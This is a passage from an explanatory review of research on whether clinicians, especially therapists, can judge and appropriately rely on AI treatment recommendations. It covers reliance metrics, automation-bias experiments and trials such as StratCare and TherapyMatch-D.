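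We can't assume that therapists would behave like these participants, who received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50. Therapists know more about patients than most people know about New York property, and might notice an unusual patient sooner. But the experiments show that a good score in forward simulation is not enough evidence that someone will catch errors.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

A clinician could pass all these tests and still ignore the model at work or follow it every time. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Asking people how much they rely on a system gives only a rough idea of how much they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

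The usual procedure has two steps. The person decides alone, sees the advice and decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them worked this way. An item for the example patient would be:

> Read the patient's record and choose CBT or counselling. Now look at the model's recommendation, which is counselling, and choose again.

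One answer reveals little, so the tester needs many patients and has to know the better choice for each. Suppose a clinician goes through 100 invented cases with these results:

| Before the clinician sees the advice | Cases | After the clinician sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | Stays right in 30 |
| Only the algorithm right | 40 | Switches in 24, keeps her wrong choice in 16 |
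| Only the clinician right | 20 | Keeps her right choice in 8, switches in 12 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Stays wrong in 10 |

The clinician alone is right in 30 + 20 = 50 cases, and the algorithm alone is right in 30 + 40 = 70. With the algorithm's advice, she is right in 30 + 24 + 8 = 62. The advice helped her, but she would have been right more often if she had always followed it.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that show where she went wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when only the algorithm is right, and relative self-reliance is how often she holds firm when only she is right:

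relative AI reliance = 24 / (24 + 16) = 60%

relative self-reliance = 8 / (8 + 12) = 40%

She holds firm in 40% of the cases where only she is right, so she switches in the other 60%, the same rate as when only the algorithm is right. She therefore shows no ability to tell good advice from bad. Switching at random in 60% of disagreements would give the same expected score of 62. She improved only because the algorithm was right in twice as many of the disagreements as she was.

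Agreement rates hide this. Her final choice matches the algorithm's in 76 cases: the 40 where they agreed from the start and the 36 where she switched. Other clinicians could start with the same choices and also end up agreeing with the algorithm 76 times, with very different results:

| Clinician | Switches when only the algorithm is right | Switches when only the clinician is right | Final agreement | Final accuracy |
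|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 24 of 40 | 12 of 20 | 76% | 62% |
| A very discerning one | 36 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 76% | 86% |
| A badly misled one | 16 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 76% | 46% |
| One who always follows the algorithm | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 70% |

The switch rate is no better, because the first three clinicians all switch in 36 of the 60 disagreements. A service that recorded only how often its therapists accepted recommendations could not tell these three apart and might consider the fourth its best user.

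Simple measures of over-reliance can't distinguish following bad advice from happening to agree with it, as Raees and Papangelis note. They count how often a person's final choice matches wrong advice, which is 22 of 30 cases for the first clinician, or 73%. But in 10 of those 22 cases, she had already made the same mistake alone.

When the clinician estimates a score instead of choosing a therapy, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which is how far she moves her estimate towards the model's forecast. If she first expects the patient to score 8 after counselling, sees the model's forecast of 11.4 and changes her estimate to 9.7, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate.

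An overall score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference.

These measures are hard to apply to real psychotherapy, because nobody can observe how a patient would have done in a therapy they didn't receive. With invented cases, the tester can decide in advance which recommendations are wrong, for example because they break a clinical guideline. A service could also test therapists on former patients, whose outcomes are on record. It would show therapists each patient's intake data, ask whether the patient went into remission, then show the model's forecast and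 ask again. This would measure how well therapists rely on a forecast, but not how well they choose between two treatments.

### How often do researchers run these tests?

Studies rarely test whether people actually understand a model, even in healthcare. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 healthcare user studies, of which 33 assessed understanding. Seventeen of those only asked people how well they understood. Only two used a questionnaire to test what people thought the model did. One concerned a chatbot that explains the causes of cancer to patients' relatives, and the other a model of heart disease risk. Many studies were also small. Of the 41 that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 or fewer participants.

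Tests with people appear to be even rarer in AI research as a whole. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or interview in the title or abstract. The researchers checked those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people. Pendse and colleagues base their "fewer than 1%" on this result.

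The true figure is probably higher, because the search missed papers that tested people without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the search had missed nine in ten of the papers that tested people, the figure would be only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which had evaluated a method with users. However, many of the 128 studies only asked participants whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one, which doesn't test understanding.

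Studies of reliance on AI measure behaviour, but rarely with professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had lay people or online workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI.

The healthcare review contains no test of understanding validated with psychologists. It includes five psychology studies, on subjects such as detecting anxiety from speech and recommending mental health support to people with chronic pain. Two of the five assessed understanding, but neither used a questionnaire. The review covers papers found up to May 2024, so a newer test may exist. Researchers rarely reuse one another's questions, which makes it hard to gather evidence on how well any one test works.

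To validate a test, researchers would have to show that therapists who had worked through a model's formulas scored higher than those who had seen only its recommendations, and that a therapist's score stayed about the same if she retook the test a week later. They would also have to show that high scorers were better at rejecting wrong recommendations. The apartment experiments give good reason to doubt this for tests of forward simulation.

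## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong recommendations?

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula did not help people correct its mistakes and sometimes made them worse at it. Explanations might help clinicians more. Researchers test this by showing clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations and looking at what they decide.

Researchers studying this question usually look for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes two forms. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, such as giving a recommended self-help workbook to a patient who the therapist knows can't read. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt, such as not asking about suicide because no alert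 appeared.

Psychotherapists rarely take part in these experiments. The article on psychologists supports its warning with a trial on physicians, and *AI assisted triage of UK patients in mental health care services* (2026) cites a review that found only 12 studies of any kind of AI decision support in mental health. The experiment closest to a choice between two therapies is about antidepressants.

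### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to read short descriptions of depressed patients and choose a drug for each. Each description mentioned an antidepressant that had already failed, a reason to avoid certain drugs, and irrelevant details such as the patient's job.

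Each clinician went through 17 scenarios in random order. Five had no recommendation. In the other 12, the screen showed five drugs, with a recommendation supposedly from software at the top. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations themselves, making eight right and four wrong. Each wrong one put an unsuitable drug, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, above four reasonable ones.

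The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and some had a "placebo" explanation, which said only that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The rest came with two experts' rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

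Five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score for a scenario was the panel's most common rating of the drug she chose. Without a recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Score after right advice | Score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
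| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four combined | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Across all 12 recommendations, clinicians scored an average of 0.356, almost the same as when they worked alone. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. Correct recommendations raised clinicians' average score by 0.027 and wrong ones lowered it by 0.058, but the two effects nearly cancelled out because correct recommendations were twice as common.

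Wrong advice significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, but they also made little use of right advice. They scored 0.384 when one of the panel's best drugs was at the top of the screen, which was not significantly more than with no advice. A more accurate system would hardly have raised their scores. If nine in ten recommendations had been right and the clinicians had responded in the same way, they would have averaged 0.9 × 0.384 + 0.1 × 0.299, or about 0.376.

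Clinicians had the lowest score in the table, 0.262, when wrong advice came with four facts about the patient as an explanation. This is significantly below the 0.357 that clinicians scored alone, so wrong advice still led them to choose worse drugs when they had this explanation. The score is not significantly below the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't prove that the four facts made wrong advice more harmful.

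The clinicians' own ratings barely reflected this. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), but the type of explanation did not significantly affect either rating.

Jacobs and colleagues also asked how familiar the clinicians were with machine learning. Those who were "not at all familiar" chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who were "extremely familiar" chose it 5% of the time. Greater familiarity went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.19), so knowledge of machine learning did not appear to make clinicians properly sceptical. Because two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, clinicians who ignored nearly all of them rejected more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

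The 5% figure is also suspiciously low, because picking at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Clinicians who claimed more familiarity also reported more confidence and rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they used them less. The researchers recruited through social media over two days in August 2019 and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Careless respondents who chose high ratings throughout could have produced this pattern, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training in machine learning.

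The main results are also limited because accuracy was measured by agreement with five specialists from the northeastern United States, not by whether patients improved, and the patients were hypothetical. Some of the disagreement with the specialists may reflect reasonable differences in how doctors prescribe. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn from experience how often a particular model was wrong, as a therapist who uses one tool for a year might.

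### The same advice from a colleague

Clinicians may judge advice differently if they think a computer produced it. In a Canadian experiment published in 2023, 83 psychiatrists, most of them still in training, read notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression and social anxiety. A dashboard showed a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation. The wording was the same for everyone, but the researchers told a randomly chosen group that AI had generated both and the others that the patient's psychiatrist had written them.

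At the first visit, the summary and the recommendation were both correct. At the second, the recommendation was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working. At the third, the summary left out side effects and serious stresses in the patient's life. At the fourth, the summary and the recommendation were both wrong.

The psychiatrists easily recognized the bad recommendations, rating them 1.80 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.37 for the correct ones. They rated the bad summaries less harshly, at 2.95 compared with 3.60 for the correct ones. A psychiatrist can tell from general knowledge that cutting an effective dose is a mistake, but has to check the full note to find out what a summary omits.

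The AI label lowered psychiatrists' ratings of correct recommendations, which averaged 3.13 when attributed to "AI" and 3.61 when attributed to "a psychiatrist". For wrong recommendations, the averages were 1.75 and 1.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The psychiatrists' distrust of AI therefore somewhat reduced their confidence in good advice without clearly helping them spot bad advice.

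These psychiatrists rated the advice but didn't choose a treatment. The antidepressant prescribers also rated wrong recommendations as less helpful, but still made worse choices after seeing them. The dashboard offered no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped with the misleading summaries.

### An explanation that reveals the mistake

The explanations in the antidepressant experiment could not expose faulty reasoning, because there was no model behind them. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in general medicine, avoided this problem by using models deliberately trained to be biased. According to The Hospitalist, the participants worked in 13 American states and included hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed patients with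 acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. Of the 457 participants, 226 saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not.

The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray marking the areas the model relied on. One biased model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. For these patients, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

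Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that participants were right about 73% of the time on their own. The table shows how many percentage points the models added to or subtracted from that figure. The number for biased models with explanations comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
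|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heatmap marked the source of the mistake, yet accuracy fell by about nine points. To recognise the mistake from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that thin bones suggest old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. Few people would work this out while also trying to make a diagnosis.

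In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation that is much easier to check. Their program reads a child's records and underlines each sentence that seems to describe a behaviour listed in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. It then counts the behaviours and applies the manual's rules to suggest whether the child has autism. The underlined sentences are a faithful explanation because the program bases its suggestion on them. If the program underlines a sentence about ordinary shyness, a clinician can see the mistake.

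Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each judged four real cases, two with the program and two without. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the program was wrong, the trainees were never right, while the trained clinicians were right 67% of the time.

Those percentages are based on very few decisions. When the advice was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, and trained clinicians got four of six right. Trained clinicians did slightly better when the program was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that chance played a large part. The result justifies a larger study of trainees, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often they miss such errors.

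Other evidence on clinical experience is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that more advanced radiology residents were far less prone to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but the study had only 20 participants. In the Canadian experiment, there was little sign that years in practice helped psychiatrists judge the advice. When Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists incorrect advice about X-rays in 2021, almost a third followed it every time, whether they thought it came from AI or from another radiologist.

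### More trust without better decisions

Many studies of explanations measure whether clinicians trust the software more, rather than whether they make better decisions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found ten that tested how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and could increase or decrease it in two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

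In one of the ten studies, 41 doctors and pharmacists made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions with recommendations from software. Explanations made them more willing to accept the recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

Doctors' trust in an AI can also depend more on whether its diagnosis matches theirs than on its stated confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations that resembled a dermatologist's reasoning raised doctors' trust scores by 17.5%. Their trust averaged 7.55 when the AI's diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it didn't, but it was almost the same whether the system displayed high confidence (6.95) or low confidence (6.96).

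Even a study that measures clinicians' decisions may not include wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. When all the advice is correct, a persuasive explanation would improve accuracy even if it made users accept every recommendation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the further gain was not significant.

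### Advice from chatbots, and training in how to use it

A therapist who consults a chatbot gets the recommendation and the reasons in the same fluent prose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. According to Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As with the antidepressants, the doctors did not benefit from advice that was better than their own judgement.

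Sánchez contrasts this with breast screening, where a large Swedish trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked. Choosing between CBT and counselling is more like the open-ended cases, because the therapist has no single spot to inspect.

In a randomised trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still scored lower on diagnosis when ChatGPT's suggestions were wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model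 Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with the sound suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones.

The course didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the physicians might have done better or worse than 73.3% on their own.

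*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had AI-literacy training. But the overall benefit can rise because doctors accept more good advice, even if they still miss the errors. Training could also make therapists distrust all advice, so a trial of it needs to include both correct and wrong recommendations and use both measures of reliance from the previous section.

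### Why explanations help so little

One possible reason is that clinicians who see an explanation may assume the recommendation is well founded, even if the explanation is poor. Jacobs and colleagues suspect something like this, because people tend to find simple explanations more convincing and the list of four facts contained less information than the prescribing rules. The chemotherapy study also supports this idea.

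But persuasion can't account for all the results. If the four facts had made recommendations more convincing, clinicians should also have followed correct advice more often. Their scores after correct advice were nearly the same with the four facts (0.397) as without an explanation (0.394). Persuasive heatmaps should also have made the biased models more damaging among the hospital clinicians, but those models did slightly less damage with heatmaps than without them.

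Another reason is that clinicians have little time to study explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with doctors and pharmacists who skipped explanations because they found them slow to use, repetitive, complex or irrelevant. Others looked at them only to confirm a decision they had already made. Clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, mostly wanted explanations for only some predictions. Kelly and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped staff with less experience make sense of ambiguous cases, but took effort to use and could encourage confirmation bias.

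Short explanations appeal to busy clinicians, but in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians scored lowest after wrong advice when they saw the shortest explanation that looked useful. What an explanation contains may matter more than its length. The patient with heart disease should not have received venlafaxine, and a list of facts in favour of a drug may omit the one that rules it out. The prescribing rules covered reasons to avoid drugs, and clinicians who saw these rules had the highest average score after wrong advice (0.327), though the difference could be due to chance.

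In psychotherapy, a chart of feature contributions can also omit relevant information. If the invented patient had already had two courses of counselling without improving, the chart would not show this.

### Designs that did better

Some researchers have had more success warning clinicians when to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

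The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light helps physicians decide which of ChatGPT's answers to examine closely, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT gave them. The researchers introduced the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The overall score also combines the sound and flawed cases.

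A similar light for psychotherapy would need a sound second opinion. If three chatbots all repeated the same popular belief about who benefits from CBT, the light would be green even if the belief were wrong. In medicine, researchers can check the light against a known diagnosis, but there is no known correct answer for a choice between two therapies.

Software can also leave uncertain cases to the clinician. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways of dividing chest X-rays between physicians and a model that detects a severe lung condition. The model was often more accurate on cases the physicians were unsure about, while the physicians were more accurate where the model's predictions were uncertain. Running the model first and passing its uncertain cases to the physicians worked better than using either alone.

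The algorithm that chooses between CBT and counselling also makes no recommendation in many cases, but this is because the predicted difference between the treatments is small, not because the prediction is uncertain. It could predict a large difference with high confidence and still be wrong. Leaving cases to the clinician prevents errors only if the model's errors are concentrated in those cases.

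An easier option is to ask clinicians for their own decision before they see the recommendation. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that steps of this kind can reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. An assessor could record "counselling" or "CBT" in a few seconds, which would make any disagreement obvious. But an assessor who has committed to an answer may be more reluctant to accept good advice, and the antidepressant prescribers already accepted too little good advice.

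The doctors and pharmacists who described skipping explanations also helped design remedies. They suggested showing an alternative recommendation that challenges the user's habits, asking the user to confirm a decision before it takes effect, and teaching people how to read the explanations. These proposals came from workshops with eight participants and are untested.

### Were the explanations too poor to be a fair test?

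Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested bad ones. The antidepressant experiment attached made-up reasons to made-up recommendations. The heatmaps showed which parts of the image the model had relied on, but not how it had interpreted them. Cinà and colleagues' distinction between images and records applies here. A heatmap highlighting low bone density leaves clinicians to work out why it matters, whereas a bar labelled "age over 80" would have shown them directly what was driving the prediction. Rosenbacke and colleagues also found that few studies in their review reported whether the explanation method was valid.

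Looking inside a model has also exposed mistakes in some cases. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that a patient would soon die. The prediction might be accurate in that hospital, but it would go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. Clinicians would not need training in statistics to see this problem if they were shown that the model relied on priests' visits.

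This is a good reason not to conclude from the experiments that explanations are useless. The experiments show only that particular explanations failed, mostly with written cases and in medicine. But in the priest example, people examined a whole model and had time to look for oddities. A therapist sees one patient's explanation during a busy clinic, and it may not include the odd input. Like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, the example mainly supports having someone inspect a model before a service adopts it.

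The reply would also be impossible to refute if every failure counted as proof that the explanation was poor. Its defenders need to say beforehand what a good explanation looks like and which errors it should reveal. For a psychotherapy model with labelled inputs, they could reasonably expect a good explanation to reveal a wrong entry, such as "unemployed" for a teacher on sick leave. They could expect it to help less often with a strange weight, because the therapist would have to recognise that the weight is strange. In a "broken leg" case, even a perfect explanation of the calculation would omit the decisive fact, because that fact isn't among the model's inputs.

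## What happened when therapists used these algorithms with real patients?

Clinical trials let researchers compare how patients fare with and without an algorithm, but researchers usually can't tell which recommendations were mistakes. They do know this in experiments with written cases, where nobody's health depends on the decision. Writing in November 2025, Lees counted only two AI models for choosing psychological treatment that researchers had tested in randomised trials: StratCare in England and the Trier Treatment Navigator in Germany.

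### One hour of training

The StratCare trial, run in four services in northern England in 2018 and 2019, randomly assigned 30 psychological wellbeing practitioners to StratCare or usual stepped care, 15 to each. These practitioners hold a postgraduate certificate in low-intensity treatments and assessed new patients by telephone in about 40 minutes. Both groups typed the same patient data into the application, but only the StratCare group saw a recommendation. The other group followed the usual stepped-care guidelines.

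All the practitioners attended two hours of training on the study's procedures. The StratCare group had an extra hour, which covered the algorithm, how it produces recommendations, and how to share them with patients. The steps for sharing a recommendation were to discuss the options, give the recommendation and the reasons for it, return to the options, answer questions and concerns, and agree on a plan. Because the extra hour included these steps, the practitioners had less than an hour of teaching on the algorithm itself. Delgadillo and colleagues do not report testing what the practitioners had understood.

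The practitioners usually followed the advice. Their decisions matched the recommendation for 523 of 583 patients (89.7%). In the control group, decisions matched what the algorithm would have recommended for 233 of 368 patients (63.3%). Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 with StratCare and 0.22 without. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement in the control group, so the usual decisions matched the algorithm's only about 10 percentage points more often than chance.

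A clinician who reviewed the trial in The Mental Elf's *Stratified care versus stepped care for depression* repeatedly mentioned this low agreement and wondered whether services should standardize their decisions more. But the low agreement doesn't show that practitioners in the control group chose badly, because they were following different rules.

Unlike the antidepressant prescribers in the previous section, who made little use of good advice, these practitioners followed almost all the advice they received. They had volunteered for the trial and had training in how to present the advice, which may explain part of the difference.

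A high rate of agreement doesn't show that practitioners relied on the algorithm appropriately. Practitioners and patients departed from the recommendation in 60 cases, and the published results don't show why, or how those patients fared. Some practitioners may have noticed a fact that the model lacked, and some patients may not have wanted a long therapy. The Mental Elf's reviewer points out that the trial did not examine patient choice or separate the results by type of high-intensity therapy.

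### Who got better

More patients went into remission from depression with StratCare. The table gives the percentage in remission at the last session, among patients whose starting scores were high enough to count.

| Outcome and patients | StratCare | Stepped care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, all | 52.3% | 45.1% | 1.40 (1.04 to 1.87) |
| Depression, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% | 1.50 (1.07 to 2.09) |
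| Depression, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% | 1.28 (0.70 to 2.35) |
| Anxiety, all | 49.4% | 46.2% | 1.19 (0.90 to 1.57) |

The overall difference for depression amounts to one extra remission for every 14 patients. StratCare cost an average of £104.50 more per patient, mainly because more patients had long treatments. About 31% of patients dropped out in each group.

The gain was statistically significant only among standard cases. The researchers had predicted in their ISRCTN registry entry that the benefit would appear specifically among complex cases, the patients whom the algorithm sends straight to high-intensity therapy. Delgadillo and colleagues suggest that some complex patients had chronic conditions that don't respond to anything these services offer, which could have hidden a benefit for the rest. They also accept that the approach may not work for complex cases as the algorithm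 defines them.

The table doesn't show that standard cases benefit more than complex ones, though. Only 225 patients had complex cases, so the estimate for them is very imprecise, and its confidence interval contains the entire interval for standard cases. The trial found an average benefit but didn't establish which patients benefited.

### Better matching, or more therapy?

StratCare raised the share of patients who had high-intensity therapy from 29.1% to 56.9%. StratCare patients attended 7.1 sessions on average, compared with 5.8 in the control group. More of them may have recovered simply because they had more therapy. If so, a service could get the same result by offering high-intensity therapy to more people without using the forecast.

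Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the trial's result may reflect the increase in high-intensity therapy instead of good matching, since services that give this therapy to more of their patients tend to have better outcomes. They propose that future trials compare services that offer it to different shares of their patients.

The results for standard cases add to the doubt. The algorithm's forecast should send these patients to low-intensity treatment, where most would have gone anyway. But 286 StratCare patients started with high-intensity therapy and only 160 were complex, so at least 126 of the 423 standard patients started there too. Practitioners departed from only 60 recommendations, so the application itself probably recommended high-intensity therapy for at least 66 of these standard patients. It does that for a standard case only when one of its fixed guideline rules applies,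 such as the one for post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of StratCare's benefit may therefore have come from applying guidelines consistently, which requires no prediction.

A trial could separate the two explanations by giving the control group as many places in high-intensity therapy as the StratCare group and letting practitioners decide who gets them. If StratCare's patients still did better, the matching would explain the difference. Until then, a practitioner can truthfully tell a patient that people assessed with StratCare did somewhat better on average, but has much weaker grounds for saying that the software's recommendation shows this patient needs intensive therapy.

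The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers measured depression at each patient's last session, which came later on average in the StratCare group, so those patients had more time to recover. The practitioners also knew which group they were in before they invited patients to take part. Those with StratCare recruited 583 patients, and those in the control group recruited 368. Delgadillo and colleagues attribute the difference to faster assessments with StratCare, since control practitioners often had to consult colleagues. But the StratCare patients were also more depressed at the start (16.1 on the PHQ-9 compared with 14.5) and more likely to be unemployed (22.5% compared with 15.2%), so the two groups of practitioners may have recruited different kinds of patients. The analysis adjusted for the depression scores but not for unemployment.

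The final analysis also treated patients as independent, because an initial check found no significant differences between practitioners. With only 30 practitioners, that check could easily have missed a real difference. Accounting for such a difference would widen the confidence interval, whose lower limit is already 1.04, close to no effect.

A second trial should settle some of these questions. Veeva's *StratCare Trial 2* describes a plan to recruit 1,252 patients from 16 NHS services and randomise whole teams. According to Tundra Space, the researchers will contact patients after 6, 12 and 18 months, so both groups will have had the same time to recover. They will also interview therapists and patients about the tool. But the comparison is again with usual stepped care. If StratCare again sends far more people to high-intensity therapy, the researchers will also struggle to separate the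 effect of matching from that of extra treatment.

AI Analytics' *StratCare Trial 2* is planned to run from July 2025 to November 2026. With that start date, the first 18-month follow-ups would be in January 2027, so the last results will probably come later than planned.

### Advice during therapy

The Trier Treatment Navigator advises therapists on how to conduct a therapy that has already been chosen. In a trial at a CBT outpatient clinic, researchers randomised 538 therapist-patient pairs. In 335 pairs the therapist could use the system, and in the other 203 the therapist worked as usual. At the start, the system recommended whether to focus the first ten sessions on solving the patient's problems, working on the patient's motivation, or a mix of the two. Later, it used the patient's questionnaire scores to warn the therapist if treatment seemed to be failing and offered tools for dealing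 with likely causes.

Patients did better when their therapists followed the recommended strategy, by about 0.3 standard deviations. This modest difference doesn't come from a randomised comparison, because the researchers randomised access to the system but each therapist decided whether to follow its advice. For example, a therapist might start with problem-solving, as recommended, and switch to motivation because the patient keeps missing sessions. That patient will probably do badly, and will count as someone whose therapist didn't follow the advice. Cases like this would make the advice look good even if it made no difference.

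The feedback had no overall effect on outcomes. Its link with outcomes depended on how useful the therapist found it, and therapists' attitude and confidence also predicted how well patients did. The researchers concluded that such systems help only when a clinic introduces them well. That may be right, but the attitudes could also be a result of the outcomes, because a therapist whose patients are improving has good reason to feel confident and to call the feedback useful. These findings give clinics a reason to pay attention to therapists' attitudes, but they don't show that teaching therapists how the model works would help, since a therapist can like a system without understanding it.

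### Choosing between CBT and counselling

The algorithm that recommends either CBT or person-centred counselling now has its own trial. According to ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), the researchers randomised whole services. Clinicians in both groups have to attend training on the software and enter patients' data, but only one group sees recommendations. Enrolment ended on 31 May 2026, and in June the researchers lowered the registered target from 432 patients to 376. The registry lists no results yet and gives February 2028 as the completion date.

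The trial is a pilot, and its results may look disappointing even if the algorithm works. The main analysis will include only patients for whom the algorithm recommends a particular therapy, about 30% of the total, or about 56 in each group. In the earlier test sample, such patients were about 21 percentage points more likely to reach remission if they had received the recommended therapy. But 57% of them had received it without an algorithm, so only the other 43% could have gained from its advice. If the trial repeated these results and every clinician followed the advice, remission rates in the two groups would differ by only about 9 percentage points. With so few patients, chance could produce a difference of up to about 18 points.

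In the summer of 2025, Lees interviewed 12 clinicians and seven patients from this trial. Six of the clinicians and four of the patients were in services that used the recommendations. All six clinicians found the software quick and easy to use, and five said it made them more confident in their decisions. Three were frustrated when the result was "either", which didn't help them choose after they had spent time entering the data.

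When the software gave a recommendation, one clinician could add the patient to a waiting list without first discussing the case in a meeting with colleagues. She described the software as "almost like another supervision". Lees considers this more efficient, and it may well shorten the wait for therapy. It also removes a second human opinion, so the service relies more on the assessing clinician to notice a bad recommendation.

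Lees asked clinicians how they explained the algorithm to patients and what happened when they disagreed with it. She did not ask them to explain how the algorithm reaches its recommendations, but some of their remarks suggest misunderstandings. One clinician took a result of "either" to mean that both therapies could be equally helpful, "so you kind of can't go wrong". The result means only that the predicted difference between the therapies is too small for the algorithm to recommend one, so a patient with a poor outlook in both would also get "either".

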